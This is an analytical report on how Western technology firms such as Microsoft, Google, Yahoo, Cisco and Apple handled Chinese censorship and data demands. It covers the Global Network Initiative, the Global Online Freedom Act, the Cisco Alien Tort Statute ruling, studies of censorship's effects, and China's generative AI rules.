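In early June 2021, just before the Tiananmen anniversary, people outside China noticed that Bing had stopped showing pictures of "tank man", the unidentified protester who stood in front of a column of tanks in 1989. A search for the phrase returned no results and advice to check the spelling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Blacklist of Political Subjects on Bing in China Grows* (2024). Engadget's *Microsoft reportedly censors searches for politically sensitive Chinese personalities* lists the United States, France and Singapore among the countries affected.

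Microsoft blamed "accidental human error" and quickly restored the pictures. Gallagher's account supports this explanation, since he reports that the company had accidentally applied its Chinese filter worldwide.

In February 2014 GreatFire had already reported that Bing was filtering Chinese-language searches for terms such as "Dalai Lama" by users outside China, and journalists' tests confirmed this, according to Citizen Lab. Quartz's *Bing’s Chinese search result ‘glitch’ still reeks of censorship* reported that Microsoft blamed "an error in our system" and said at the time that it did not apply Chinese legal requirements outside China.

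### Missing search suggestions in North America

Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) found a less obvious problem in the suggestions Bing offers as someone types. When a name is missing from the suggestions, users can still type it in full and search for it, but they are less likely to come across a subject they had not thought of.

In December 2021 the researchers tested 97,698 names in English letters and 7,186 in Chinese characters, taken from widely read Wikipedia articles about people. They typed each name three ways: without its last letter, in full, and with a space after it. Because Bing might fail to suggest a name simply because it was obscure, they counted a missing name as censored only if people in the region being tested had searched Bing for it at least 35 times in six months.

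Researchers found 32 censored names in Chinese characters with Bing set to English and the United States. Thirty of these were politically sensitive in China, mostly the names of Communist Party leaders. In a random sample of 120 uncensored names, only 11 were politically sensitive. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance is far below one in a trillion.

The evidence for names in English letters is less clear. Most of the censored names belonged to pornographic performers, and the filter also caught Dick Cheney because of his first name. Only 11 were politically sensitive in China, including Xi Jinping and the dissident Liu Xiaobo, and the first statistical test was inconclusive with so few. The researchers then looked only at Chinese names written in the standard Latin spelling. All eight censored names in this group were politically sensitive, compared with 15% of a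 random sample, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Canadian users were also affected, as were people who searched from the Windows start menu or on DuckDuckGo, a search engine that takes suggestions from Bing.

Microsoft replied on 17 May 2022 that it could no longer reproduce some of the findings and had corrected a setting that kept valid suggestions from appearing. The next day the researchers typed every date of the year into Bing. In the American version, "june fourth" was the only date that produced no suggestions.

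Nobody has shown that Chinese officials asked for any of this. The list of missing names varied between countries and over time, which Citizen Lab thought more consistent with an accident than deliberate policy. American and Chinese users received many of the same suggestions, so Bing may have used shared data. Bing bases its suggestions partly on past searches, so censorship in China could have kept dissidents' names out by reducing searches for them. But this does not explain why Xi's name was missing, since people in China can search for him.

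Alternatively, the people who maintain Bing may not have recognised the problem. Many of its core engineers work in China, including some who work on the international version. They may have regarded the filtering as normal or failed to notice it.

Microsoft keeps its Chinese cloud service physically separate from the global one, but it has not separated Bing to the same extent. Citizen Lab suggested either splitting Bing into two independent services or ending the censorship. A split would protect users abroad better than correcting each mistake after someone finds it, but it would not help users in China and might cut them off from more foreign information.

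### Bing in China in 2026

In March 2024 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, urged Microsoft to consider withdrawing Bing from China (Gallagher, 2024, *US Senator urges Microsoft to withdraw Bing from China*). Microsoft said in response to Bloomberg's investigation that leaving would "cut people off from information they otherwise have through Bing". Bing was then the only Western search engine accessible in the mainland and the second most popular there, far behind Baidu.

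Gallagher's sources gave more practical reasons for staying. Bing is built into Windows and is the default search engine in Microsoft's Edge browser, so removing it would be complicated. Closing the Chinese service could also put Microsoft in an awkward position with the engineers in China who develop Bing for the rest of the world.

By August 2026 Microsoft was retreating from other parts of the Chinese market. AsiaOne describes a decline over five years that affected at least 15 branch offices, although demand for AI was helping the company keep some business there. Citizen Lab's measurements date from 2021 to 2023, so they may no longer describe how heavily Bing filters its results.

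## Attempts to bind companies to a rule other than local law

Microsoft helped found the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in October 2008, eight months before it opened Bing in China. GNI member companies agree to protect free expression and privacy when governments make demands on them, and to interpret those demands narrowly. Two other attempts to hold companies to more than local law came from the United States: a bill called the Global Online Freedom Act, and lawsuits by people who said American companies had helped China persecute them.

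### What GNI members promise

The Global Network Initiative (2024) says it grew out of two years of negotiation between companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. MSI Integrity's *Global Network Initiative*, an outside profile, traces the initiative to the alleged complicity of technology companies in censorship and privacy violations in China and elsewhere.

Its approach to local law matches Principle 23 of the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under that principle, companies should "comply with all applicable laws and respect internationally recognized human rights". When the two conflict, they should still look for ways to honour human rights principles. The official commentary adds that they should do so as far as circumstances allow and be able to show what they tried. This asks more of companies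 than the local-law rule does, but it does not tell them to break the law.

The Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines* turn this into procedures. The table lists some of their promises alongside events in China, including events at companies that were not members at the time.

| What members promise | What happened in China |
|---|---|
| Ask for demands in writing, with the legal basis and the official's name | Police preferred to phone or meet Zoom's staff, and left no copies of their identification |
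| Have a senior manager oversee and approve the handling of demands | Yahoo's Beijing lawyers released user data without sending headquarters the details |
| Interpret a government's jurisdiction narrowly, for example by limiting compliance to users in that country | Zoom closed accounts in the United States |
| Tell users what the company has removed, why, and on whose authority | Google.cn showed a general notice; Bing Translate deleted whole translations without explanation |
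| Use "best efforts" to make business partners follow the principles | TOM copied Skype users' messages to its own servers |
| Assess the risks of collecting and storing personal data in a country | Yahoo and Apple put user data where Chinese police could demand it |

Members also promise to seek clarification of demands that seem too broad or conflict with human rights, and to challenge them in local courts "in appropriate cases". GNI accepts that a company cannot challenge every demand. The promise is less useful in China than it would be in Britain, because Chinese courts offer little protection against state security.

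The order about Shi Tao would have passed several of these tests, because it was in writing, carried the seal of a named agency and cited a suspected crime. A GNI member would still have had to ask whether human rights law allows a government to punish that crime, and to hand over as little as possible. But under the guidelines, managers should also act consistently with "the safety and liberty of company personnel". That is sensible, and Yahoo's executives defended the disclosure on the same grounds. Once the data and the staff were in Beijing, the GNI rules might not have changed the result. They would have been more useful earlier, when Yahoo was deciding where to keep the data.

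The Global Network Initiative's *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* says that GNI "does not dictate" whether a member company should enter or leave a country, though GNI expects the company to study the likely effects on human rights. The paper acknowledges that following the principles may lead a government to block a service.

The promises have also become slightly more cautious. In an apparently earlier text, the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Principles*, members promised to "respect and protect" users' privacy against improper demands. In the current version, *The GNI Principles*, they promise to "respect and work to protect" it. The newer wording is weaker but probably more honest, since no company can guarantee that it will succeed.

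### Who joined, and how GNI checks them

Aung's *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* lists Google, Microsoft and Yahoo as the founding companies of the Global Network Initiative (GNI). LinkedIn joined later. Zoom became an observer in August 2021, according to GNI's *Zoom Joins GNI as a Company Observer* (2021), and has since become a full member. Apple and Cisco do not appear in GNI's published lists of assessed companies or on its 2024 board.

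Independent assessors examine each company's policies, interview employees and study how it handled particular government demands. The board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) then decides whether the company is trying in good faith to apply the principles and is improving, according to GNI's *Foster Accountability*. In its 2015/16 review, GNI found all five companies it assessed compliant, including Microsoft and LinkedIn. LinkedIn was running its censored Chinese site at the time. The finding is consistent with GNI's rules, because the assessment measures a company's effort rather than how much censorship its users experience.

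Outsiders cannot easily tell how demanding the assessments are:

- Assessors do not see everything. In its first report on its founding companies, the Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014), it acknowledged that companies had limited access to some information by invoking attorney-client privilege.
- Companies can correct factual errors and suggest redactions before the board sees a report, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ*.
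- The reports on individual companies are confidential. The public versions combine cases and leave some anonymous, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment Reports*.
- Company employees held six of the 14 full seats on the board listed in the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Annual Report 2024*. Two of them worked for Google and Yahoo.

Amnesty International took part in the early talks but declined to join because it thought the principles were too weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation was a member until October 2013, when it resigned after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance. It said American secrecy rules kept companies from being open with the other members. Yahoo's lawyers in China had cited a similar obstacle when Hong Kong's privacy commissioner asked for the order about Shi Tao.

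GNI defends confidentiality by arguing that companies will not show assessors sensitive files if the files then become public, and that publishing their methods would make it harder to resist governments. This is plausible, particularly in China, where describing an order may be a crime. But confidentiality also means that outsiders probably cannot verify GNI's best successes in China, if there are any.

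The public record shows little sign that membership in the Global Network Initiative (GNI) changed how companies behaved in China. Google was a member when it began Project Dragonfly in 2017. GNI's guidelines call for a human rights impact assessment before a company enters a market where free expression is poorly protected, but Google has not published one for Dragonfly. Microsoft was a member throughout the years in which employees say Bing filtered more than it had to. Zoom did adopt several practices GNI recommends, including legal review in the United States and limiting the effect of Chinese demands to users in China, but it promised these in 2020, before it joined, so the scandal over the closed accounts explains them better than GNI membership does.

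### The Global Online Freedom Act

Congressman Chris Smith introduced the Global Online Freedom Act on 16 February 2006, the day after Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and Cisco testified about China before the House. Unlike GNI's principles, the bill would have been binding. The US government would have designated certain countries as "Internet-restricting", and American companies would have faced these rules there:

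- They could not store users' personal information in the country.
- They could not give officials information that identified a user, except for legitimate law enforcement as determined by the US Justice Department. A user harmed by a breach could sue.
- They could not change search results at the request of the country's officials. In the version of 2007, Smith replaced this with a duty to tell the State Department which terms they filtered.

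The ban on storing data would have dealt with the source of Yahoo's problem, which was that its Beijing office could access the accounts. It would also have let local employees truthfully tell the police that they did not have the data and could not get it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in October 2007, but the full House never voted on it. Smith reintroduced it several times up to 2013, without success. Companies objected that they could not obey both American and Chinese law and would have to leave China, which would push users towards Chinese services that censored more. The bill would also have required American officials to judge individual requests from foreign police, which was likely to cause diplomatic disputes. GNI gave Congress another reason to wait, because the companies could say they were already dealing with the problem. By 2011 Smith had replaced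 the main bans with a requirement that companies listed on US stock exchanges disclose their human rights policies, with an exemption for members of an initiative like GNI. He kept controls on exporting censorship and surveillance equipment.

It is hard to say how well the original version would have worked. Apple's experience suggests that an American prohibition can matter, because Apple regularly challenged Chinese requests for iCloud content while US law forbade it to comply. But Apple mostly stopped challenging them after it gave legal ownership of the data to a Chinese company. Other companies could have responded to Smith's bill in the same way, and Yahoo had already handed its Chinese business to Alibaba by the time he introduced it.

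### What the plaintiffs said Cisco had done

Yahoo settled the lawsuit over Shi Tao and Wang Xiaoning before a court decided whether obeying Chinese law was a defence. A case against Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, lasted much longer. Falun Gong practitioners and relatives of missing practitioners sued the company and two of its executives in California in 2011.

The plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) alleged that Cisco had helped to build the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system that the Chinese authorities used to find Falun Gong members. According to the allegations set out in Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build the system, so officials invited American companies to submit designs. Cisco's marketing material in China allegedly promoted its technology as useful for *douzheng*,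 the "violent struggle" campaigns against the movement. The plaintiffs said its engineers in San Jose then designed software that analysed Falun Gong members' internet activity to identify individual users, and that police arrested and tortured people they found this way and used information about their families to force them to renounce their beliefs.

The plaintiffs argued that Cisco had aided and abetted abuse, not that it had tortured anyone itself. Under this theory, someone who knowingly helps another person commit a serious wrong can also be liable. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, accepted the theory in July 2023, requiring knowing assistance that had a substantial effect on the abuse. It also allowed one plaintiff, an American citizen, to pursue the two executives for aiding torture.

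The case against Cisco depended largely on how far it had adapted its products. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supported the company in court, said it had "lawfully sold networking hardware and software". A router sends a dissident's email and a hospital's records in the same way, and a manufacturer held responsible for every customer's crimes could hardly sell to any police force. This argument is strong for standard equipment but much weaker for software designed to identify members of one religious movement.

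No court decided which description was right, but some evidence has come from outside the case. *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the Associated Press reviewed a 2008 Cisco presentation in which the company claimed its products could identify more than 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. Other presentations called the material a "threat".

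This case also differs from Yahoo's because no Chinese official ordered Cisco to do the work. The company allegedly competed for it. Since China had declared Falun Gong organisations illegal in 1999, the local-law rule would have given Cisco no reason to refuse.

### The Supreme Court's decision

On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the case without deciding whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged. Their main claims relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over violations of international law but does not specify who may sue for what. In 2004 the Court had allowed judges to recognise new kinds of claim in limited circumstances. It now ruled, by six votes to three, that they could no longer do so.

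Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, gave two reasons. Such suits almost always require a court to judge a foreign government, which could harm US foreign policy, and creating a right to sue is a job for Congress. A Ninth Circuit judge had made the first point about Cisco, noting that a court could not rule against the company without finding that the Chinese Communist Party and China's police ministry had violated international law.

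Sotomayor replied that Congress and several administrations had already publicly condemned the persecution, so a suit against an American company was unlikely to do much more damage. China had filed a brief objecting to an earlier case but not to this one. She also noted that Cisco did not dispute that international law prohibited all seven alleged abuses and recognised liability for helping to commit them.

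The claims against the executives relied on the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which lets victims sue an individual who "subjects" someone to torture under a foreign government's authority. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the Act does not cover people who only helped others commit torture.

### Which claims remain

Under the Alien Tort Statute, plaintiffs can apparently still sue over the three offences that lawmakers had in mind in the eighteenth century: piracy, attacks on ambassadors, and violations of safe conduct (a government's promise of safe passage). These have little to do with internet companies. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026), whose author had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, expects human rights cases to rely instead on the torture act, a statute against human trafficking, or foreign law.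 The torture act still covers people who order or carry out torture, but a company that supplies a name or a surveillance system does neither.

Shi and Wang had sued Yahoo under the same two statutes. If they sued today, their claim that Yahoo assisted in their torture and detention would almost certainly fail. Few such plaintiffs ever won a final judgment, but many obtained settlements, as Barrett acknowledges in the opinion. Shi and Wang's lawsuit, along with other pressure on Yahoo, led to a settlement and a fund for dissidents. A company in Yahoo's position would now have much less reason to settle.

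Other defendants quickly used the ruling. On 14 July, CACI, a defence contractor that former prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had sued, told a federal appeals court that the ruling also barred the claims against it (CACI 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation called the decision a victory. *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the ruling prevented any effective examination under federal law of Cisco's role.

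The ruling also weakens part of the UN Guiding Principles. Under Principle 23, companies should treat the risk of contributing to gross human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance, partly because victims increasingly sue across borders. In American courts, that legal risk is now small. Congress could restore it by passing a law that expressly covers aiding and abetting.

### Looking behind the word "law"

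Under any of these rules, a company could not defend itself just by showing that a demand was lawful where it was made. It would have to consider the purpose of the demand and the procedure behind it. The rules differ mainly in who judges the demand. GNI leaves that to the company, subject to a confidential review. Smith's bill would have left it to the US Justice Department, before the company released any data. The Alien Tort Statute left it to a court, years after the harm.

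The procedure behind a government demand is easier to check than its purpose. A lawyer can see whether the demand is in writing, who signed it and whether a judge approved it, although China's police can issue valid orders without a judge. To assess the purpose, someone has to know how officials use a charge such as "state secrets" and what has happened to people accused of it before. Yahoo's Beijing office had the notices from earlier cases in its files. An AI system that applied human rights law to such demands would need access to similar history.

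## Does a censored service do more good than no service?

The Global Network Initiative lets each member decide whether to operate in a country like China. Companies that stayed have usually argued that people there are better off with a censored service than with none. Apple and Microsoft have used versions of this argument, but Google made it most fully in 2006, when it opened google.cn.

### Google's argument in 2006

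Elliot Schrage told Congress that Google could stay out of China or set up there, and that either choice would partly conflict with its mission. He acknowledged a strong argument for staying out, that Google should not actively help limit access to information. But he expected that if Google stayed out, its share of Chinese search would shrink towards zero, leaving users with search engines that might care less about access. He said that by setting up in China, Google could provide "more access to more information to more Chinese citizens more reliably".

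Whether a censored service did more good than none depended partly on what people in China searched for. According to Schrage, the vast majority of searches were for local material such as news, businesses, weather and games, and even people interested in politics mostly preferred Chinese sites. He therefore expected filtering to affect fewer than 2% of searches. Google meant its notices and the unfiltered google.com to limit the harm further. A strong foreign rival would also push Chinese search engines to improve.

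Schrage cited a survey of internet users in five Chinese cities, in which 63% thought people would learn more about politics by going online. Only 7.6% thought anyone should control political content on the internet, so Google could hardly say its users wanted the filter.

The argument has four premises:

- **The realistic alternative is worse.** People who lose the service will turn to one that is more censored or less safe.
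- **The service adds no new harm.** It hides only what the authorities would have hidden anyway.
- **Demands stay stable.** Officials do not ask for much more than they did when the company arrived.
- **The company can leave.** If conditions get worse, it is still able to withdraw.

Google kept to this reasoning even when it changed its China strategy. In a January 2010 statement, quoted in the Hear Ye! blog post *Big changes in Google's China strategy* (2010), the company said it had believed the benefits of google.cn "outweighed our discomfort in agreeing to censor some results". A reader of the post commented that without Google the market would belong to companies with less sense of responsibility.

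### Complicity

At the 2006 hearing, Congressman Chris Smith accused the companies of "enabling dictatorship", according to Radio Free Asia's *U.S. Legislators Take Aim at Internet Firms in China* (2006). Google could not answer this charge just by showing that its users were better off, because a company can benefit people while also helping someone else to wrong them, which ethicists call complicity.

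In *Google, Human Rights, and Moral Compromise*, the business ethicist George Brenkert argues that Google was complicit in China's censorship. He understands freedom of information as a right not to have information blocked, not a right to receive it from any particular company. A search engine that leaves out pages for its own reasons therefore violates nobody's right, as long as people can find those pages elsewhere. But google.cn was part of a government effort to keep certain pages from everyone in China. Brenkert calls this "obedient complicity", in which a company follows a government's rules and so supports serious, deliberate violations of human rights. He compares Google to a business that followed apartheid rules in South Africa.

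A UN document that Brenkert discusses sets a narrower test for companies that assist in abuses. The assistance counts only if the abuse would probably not have happened in the same way, or to the same extent, without it. Google's assistance would clearly not count, since the firewall already blocked the pages. Brenkert thinks the test is a poor guide, and he is right, because if a government has several willing helpers, each can say that another would have helped instead.

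He also rejects another ethicist Michael Santoro's proposal that a company has a duty to protect a human right only if it can influence the government and survive retaliation. Under that rule, a company with no influence could take part in a wide range of abuses without accepting any responsibility for them.

Brenkert found Google's own defence inadequate because Schrage had not mentioned human rights and had treated all information as equivalent. He wrote that more pages about "happy picnics on Tiananmen Square" do not make up for missing pages about the massacre.

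Other writers reject any cooperation. The book chapter *Internet Companies and the Great Firewall of China* concludes that a socially responsible company must not help an authoritarian government censor. Its argument relies on natural law, the idea that some moral principles hold regardless of what governments enact.

Critics can also object that a well-known Western company makes censorship look normal. Radio Free Asia quoted a defender of China's rules as saying that Western and Chinese internet laws had basically the same objectives, and that foreigners who criticised China were applying a double standard. Google had made this argument easier by comparing google.cn with its filtered sites in France and Germany. The effect on public opinion is hard to measure. Google's notice about missing results may have made censorship look less normal to some users, by reminding them that the government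 was hiding something.

### When a compromise is justified

Brenkert found Google complicit but did not conclude that it should leave China. He thought filtering was wrong in itself, but that Google also had responsibilities to its users, employees and shareholders, and could not meet them all. In his view, a company in that position may break one of its principles if the compromise passes four tests. Writing before Google withdrew, he thought google.cn broadly passed them.

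| Test | What it asks | Brenkert's view of google.cn |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Does the compromise disadvantage companies that keep to the principle, and would keeping to it demand too much? | Google's competitors were all filtering, and staying out could do it serious damage |
| Harm | How severe, widespread and lasting is the harm, and does it add to what people already suffer? | Google threatened nobody's life directly and hid nothing more than the government did |
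| Integrity | Has the company weighed its values seriously and openly? | Google did not act casually, and it protected its core mission |
| Mitigation | Has the company reduced the harm where it can? | Google showed notices, kept email and blogs out of China, and promised to review its decision |

This test is more demanding than Google's own argument. A company that passes has still done something wrong, so its critics are entitled to keep complaining, and it should keep looking for a way to stop censoring. If conditions change enough, it has to stop, even if that means leaving China.

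Some of Brenkert's assumptions now look doubtful. He thought giving up the Chinese market could seriously damage Google, but Google earned little of its revenue there when it stopped censoring in 2010. He also suggested that Google could do more to reduce the harm by publishing the terms it filtered and telling users how to get round the blocks, but it would probably have lost its licence for doing either.

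His harm test depends on what people in China lose when a foreign service censors itself or disappears. Several studies have measured parts of that loss.

### What students read when nothing was blocked

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and recorded what they did with it. According to their 2018 draft, Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 students from two universities in November 2015. They set aside the 331 who already had a way round the firewall and randomly chose two-thirds of the rest to receive a free 18-month subscription to a fast, reliable tool for reaching blocked sites.

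Some of the students also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news. For the first two months, they received a newsletter that described blocked news sites and explained that these sites often covered sensitive events differently from Chinese media. Over the next two months, they could take four quizzes, each of which paid $2.50 for a correct answer. The answers were on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition.

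Only 55% of the students given access without encouragement activated the tool. The way the researchers offered it does not seem to explain this, because 86% of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service, offered the same way, activated the account within a week. Fewer than 5% of the students who actively used the tool without encouragement regularly read foreign news.

The newsletters had little effect on what students read, but the quizzes had a larger one, which lasted after the payments stopped. Across all the students who received both access and encouragement, time spent reading the New York Times rose by an average of 3.4 minutes a week. That is about a quarter of the 12.9 minutes a week that the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States spent on its site. About 23% of these students later paid to keep their access.

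Reading foreign news also changed the students' views. They became more sceptical of the government, more pessimistic about the economy and more likely to plan to study abroad. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that newly exposed students were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong. But the information did not spread far. When a student who read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, their roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it.

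These results support Schrage's view that most people would rarely notice what google.cn left out. They give less reason to think Google's notice helped, because it told users only that results were missing, and the newsletters had little effect even though they told students much more. Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look." Search engines are one of the main ways people learn where to look, but google.cn could not help them do that on political subjects.

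A company's defence that few users search for political news is also weaker if censorship helped to cause the low demand. Chen and Yang conclude that Chinese censorship works partly because people have not had the chance to learn what uncensored news is worth to them.

The students were not typical of people in China, since most attended an elite university. About a quarter left the study before the final survey. The researchers could see how long students spent on Google or Facebook but not what they searched for or read there, so the researchers may have missed some political reading.

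### What people did when Instagram disappeared

Hobbs and Roberts (2018) studied what happens when the authorities suddenly block a popular foreign service. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts collected Instagram posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. Anyone who posted from there after the block must have been using a VPN or a similar tool.

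The average number of people posting each day in the researchers' sample fell by 47%, from 6,368 to 3,376. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China in a single day. The number of people in China opening Twitter accounts also rose by more than 600%, although the firewall already blocked Twitter. Most of the accounts these new users first followed belonged to entertainers and athletes. But blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including pages about the 1989 crackdown, also received many more views. The researchers could not tell which countries these views came from.

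Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People get a VPN to keep up a habit, then find they can reach everything else the firewall blocks. For these people, losing Instagram increased their access to information, which is the opposite of what Google's first premise implies. Users of a foreign service that censors itself to stay in China don't have this reason to get a VPN.

In the Beijing experiment, nearly 21% of the students who had access but no encouragement intended to keep it, although almost none of them read foreign news. Chen and Yang suggest that they wanted Google, social media and entertainment. If a good censored version of Google had been available in China, some of them might not have wanted to keep their access.

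However, nearly half of Instagram's users in the sample stopped posting. Hobbs and Roberts expect the gateway effect mainly when a block is sudden, the service has no good substitute and people face little risk of punishment. Google's case did not meet the first two conditions, because the authorities slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely, and users could switch to Baidu. Roberts calls obstacles like this slowdown "friction". The Open Technology Fund explains that small inconveniences can greatly reduce what people read, because most are unwilling to spend long looking for a particular piece of information.

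Getting round the firewall also seems to have become less common. ChinaFile's *IV. Evading the Locknet* puts VPN use below 10% and attributes the apparent decline to the government's crackdown and to Chinese apps that have replaced foreign ones. It quotes a provider of these tools who said that a "massive population" did not know there was an outside internet.

Some newer evidence comes from a leak of more than 100,000 documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that monitored internet traffic in Xinjiang in 2022 and 2023. *China's VPN Crackdown* (2026), an analysis by the German think tank GPPi, found signs that people there still wanted foreign content. But Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reported that the leak showed minimal VPN use. Xinjiang is under much heavier surveillance than most of China, so these findings may not apply elsewhere. HRIC also reported that when a video about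 the 1989 protest movement spread widely in May 2026, many young Chinese were surprised to learn how large the movement had been.

If fewer people can or will use a VPN, someone who loses a foreign service is more likely to use a Chinese substitute. Google's first premise is therefore probably more accurate now than when China blocked Instagram.

### What Google's exit cost

Several groups of economists have used Google's 2010 withdrawal as a natural experiment because it affected some companies much more than others. Kong, Lin and colleagues, in *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, found a large and lasting fall in the amount and quality of innovation at Chinese companies that relied on foreign knowledge. These companies also cited fewer foreign patents. The effect was stronger in industries dominated by foreign technology and at companies with few other sources of foreign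 information.

Zheng and Wang studied the complete block of Google in 2014 instead. They compared the US patents of inventors in China with those of similar inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, before and after the block. Inventors in China began to draw on ideas closer to what they already knew, and the economic value of their inventions fell. These inventors could still use scientific databases, so the researchers think Google had helped them find and understand unfamiliar work.

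Investors also lost information when Google withdrew. Xu, Xuan and Zheng (2021), in *Internet searching and stock price crash risk*, found that the risk of a sudden share price collapse rose by 19% for companies that people had often searched for on Google. These companies' share prices also reacted 36% more strongly to negative posts online. In RMIT's *Restricting internet searches causes stock market instability*, Zheng explains that restricted search gave companies opportunities to hide bad news. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2020), in *Panda Games*, found that Chinese companies with foreign operations published more positive annual reports after Google left, which let insiders sell more shares at higher prices.

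These studies are the best evidence for Google's claim that its service helped people in China. Much of the loss involved science, technology and business, which google.cn probably filtered little. An engineer looking for foreign patents clearly lost something. An article from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, suggested that another search engine is no improvement if it leaves out the most important history, but that may be true only for someone searching for a subject like the Tiananmen killings.

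The 2010 studies measure the effects of losing a fast, dependable Google service inside mainland China, not of losing Google completely, because people there could often still use its uncensored Hong Kong search engine until 2014. If the partial loss reduced innovation, a complete loss may have done more harm, as Zheng and Wang's results suggest. None of these studies measured what people learned about politics, so they cannot show whether the benefits of a censored service outweighed the harm of the censorship.

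### Growing demands and the difficulty of leaving

Within three years, officials tried to extend Google's filtering from google.cn to google.com, although Google had assumed their demands would stay stable. Apple and LinkedIn also faced wider demands after agreeing to narrower ones. The Belfer Center's *Google and Global Ethics* argues that Google withdrew as much because the hacking of Gmail endangered dissidents as because censorship was worsening.

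In 2006 the Committee to Protect Journalists thought that companies could resist such demands, and told Congress that they should use the leverage their better technology and dominant market position gave them (CPJ 2006). But Chinese officials did not let Google stop filtering, even though it had a large share of the country's search market. Foreign companies probably have less leverage now that people can use Chinese alternatives for most things.

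The longer a company stays, the more it may depend on China. Apple, for example, would find leaving far more expensive than Google did. Even Google did not leave completely. When it stopped censoring, it said it intended to keep its research work and a sales team in China.

A company that leaves may also be unable to return. In summer 2025, a fake announcement that Google could resume full service on 1 September spread on Chinese social media. Google denied it, according to Caixin Global's *Google Denies Rumors It Is Resuming Full Services on Chinese Mainland* (2025). Its search engine was still unavailable in mainland China fifteen years after it withdrew. Managers who expect leaving to be permanent have a strong reason to accept the next demand, especially if it is only slightly worse than the last.

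A company that promises to leave could make that promise more credible by deciding in advance which demands it would refuse. Google did not do this publicly in 2006, although keeping Gmail out of China set one practical limit.

### Search, email, app stores and cloud storage

The argument for a censored service is strongest for search. Most people who lose a foreign search engine will use Baidu, and the studies of Google's exit suggest that this does them real harm. The firewall would hide most of the filtered pages anyway, and a company can stop filtering whenever it is prepared to accept the consequences. But the argument holds only if the company hides little more than the firewall does and does not keep search histories that officials can obtain. It is doubtful that Bing meets the first condition, because Microsoft has a broad rule against searches containing Xi Jinping's surname. Google's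 Dragonfly prototype would have failed the second, because it linked searches to phone numbers. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google needs to clarify its position on human rights*, a scientist who had resigned over the project complained that Google's leaders never explained its concessions on surveillance.

An email service that stores its accounts in China is much harder to defend than a censored search engine. A search engine that hides pages the firewall already blocks may change very little, but an email provider can give the police information they could not get elsewhere. Only Yahoo could have supplied the log-ins for Shi Tao's Yahoo account, even if a Chinese email company would have obeyed the same order. Yahoo could also have stored the accounts abroad, which would have given users an alternative to Chinese email.

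For app stores, the answer depends on the app. A censored iPhone still gives its owner many useful apps, and removing a news app adds little harm if the firewall already blocks the news site. Removing VPN apps does more harm. When China blocked Instagram in 2014, people found VPNs among the iPhone apps within a day. Apple removed most of these apps in 2017, which made it harder for its customers to get around later blocks this way. Tim Cook defended the removal by saying that other app stores faced the same rules, but Android users can install apps without a store, so in this respect a censored iPhone may be worse than an Android phone.

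Cloud storage has benefits, such as backups of photos and documents, but it also collects years of private information in one place. If officials can obtain the encryption keys, they can read material that might otherwise have stayed on people's own devices. Leaving the market would not undo any disclosure, and Apple no longer legally owns its Chinese users' iCloud data. These objections are much weaker for people who turn on Apple's Advanced Data Protection, if it works in mainland China as described.

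Filtering and disclosing user data also harm different people. People who miss some information because of filtering usually benefit from the rest of the service, so it makes sense to ask whether they are better off overall. Shi Tao spent more than eight years in prison after Yahoo disclosed his data. He would probably have been better off without a Yahoo account, and the convenience of email for millions of other people did not compensate him.

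Brenkert's tests support the same distinction. He defended google.cn partly because it did not directly threaten anyone's life and Google had kept email and blogs out of China. Neither reason would have applied to Yahoo's Chinese email service.

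## Apple Intelligence and chatbots under Chinese AI rules

An AI assistant answers questions like a search engine, and it can also read the private messages and documents on a person's phone. One product can therefore raise both problems that Google and Yahoo faced separately. Apple Intelligence, a set of features for recent iPhones, is the first large case of a Western company bringing such an assistant under Chinese law. It summarises messages, edits photos, translates conversations and answers questions. Apple launched it in the United States in October 2024, but Chinese iPhone owners were still waiting for it in early December 2026.

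### What the rules require

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other agencies. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids output that incites subversion, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, along with violent, obscene and discriminatory material.

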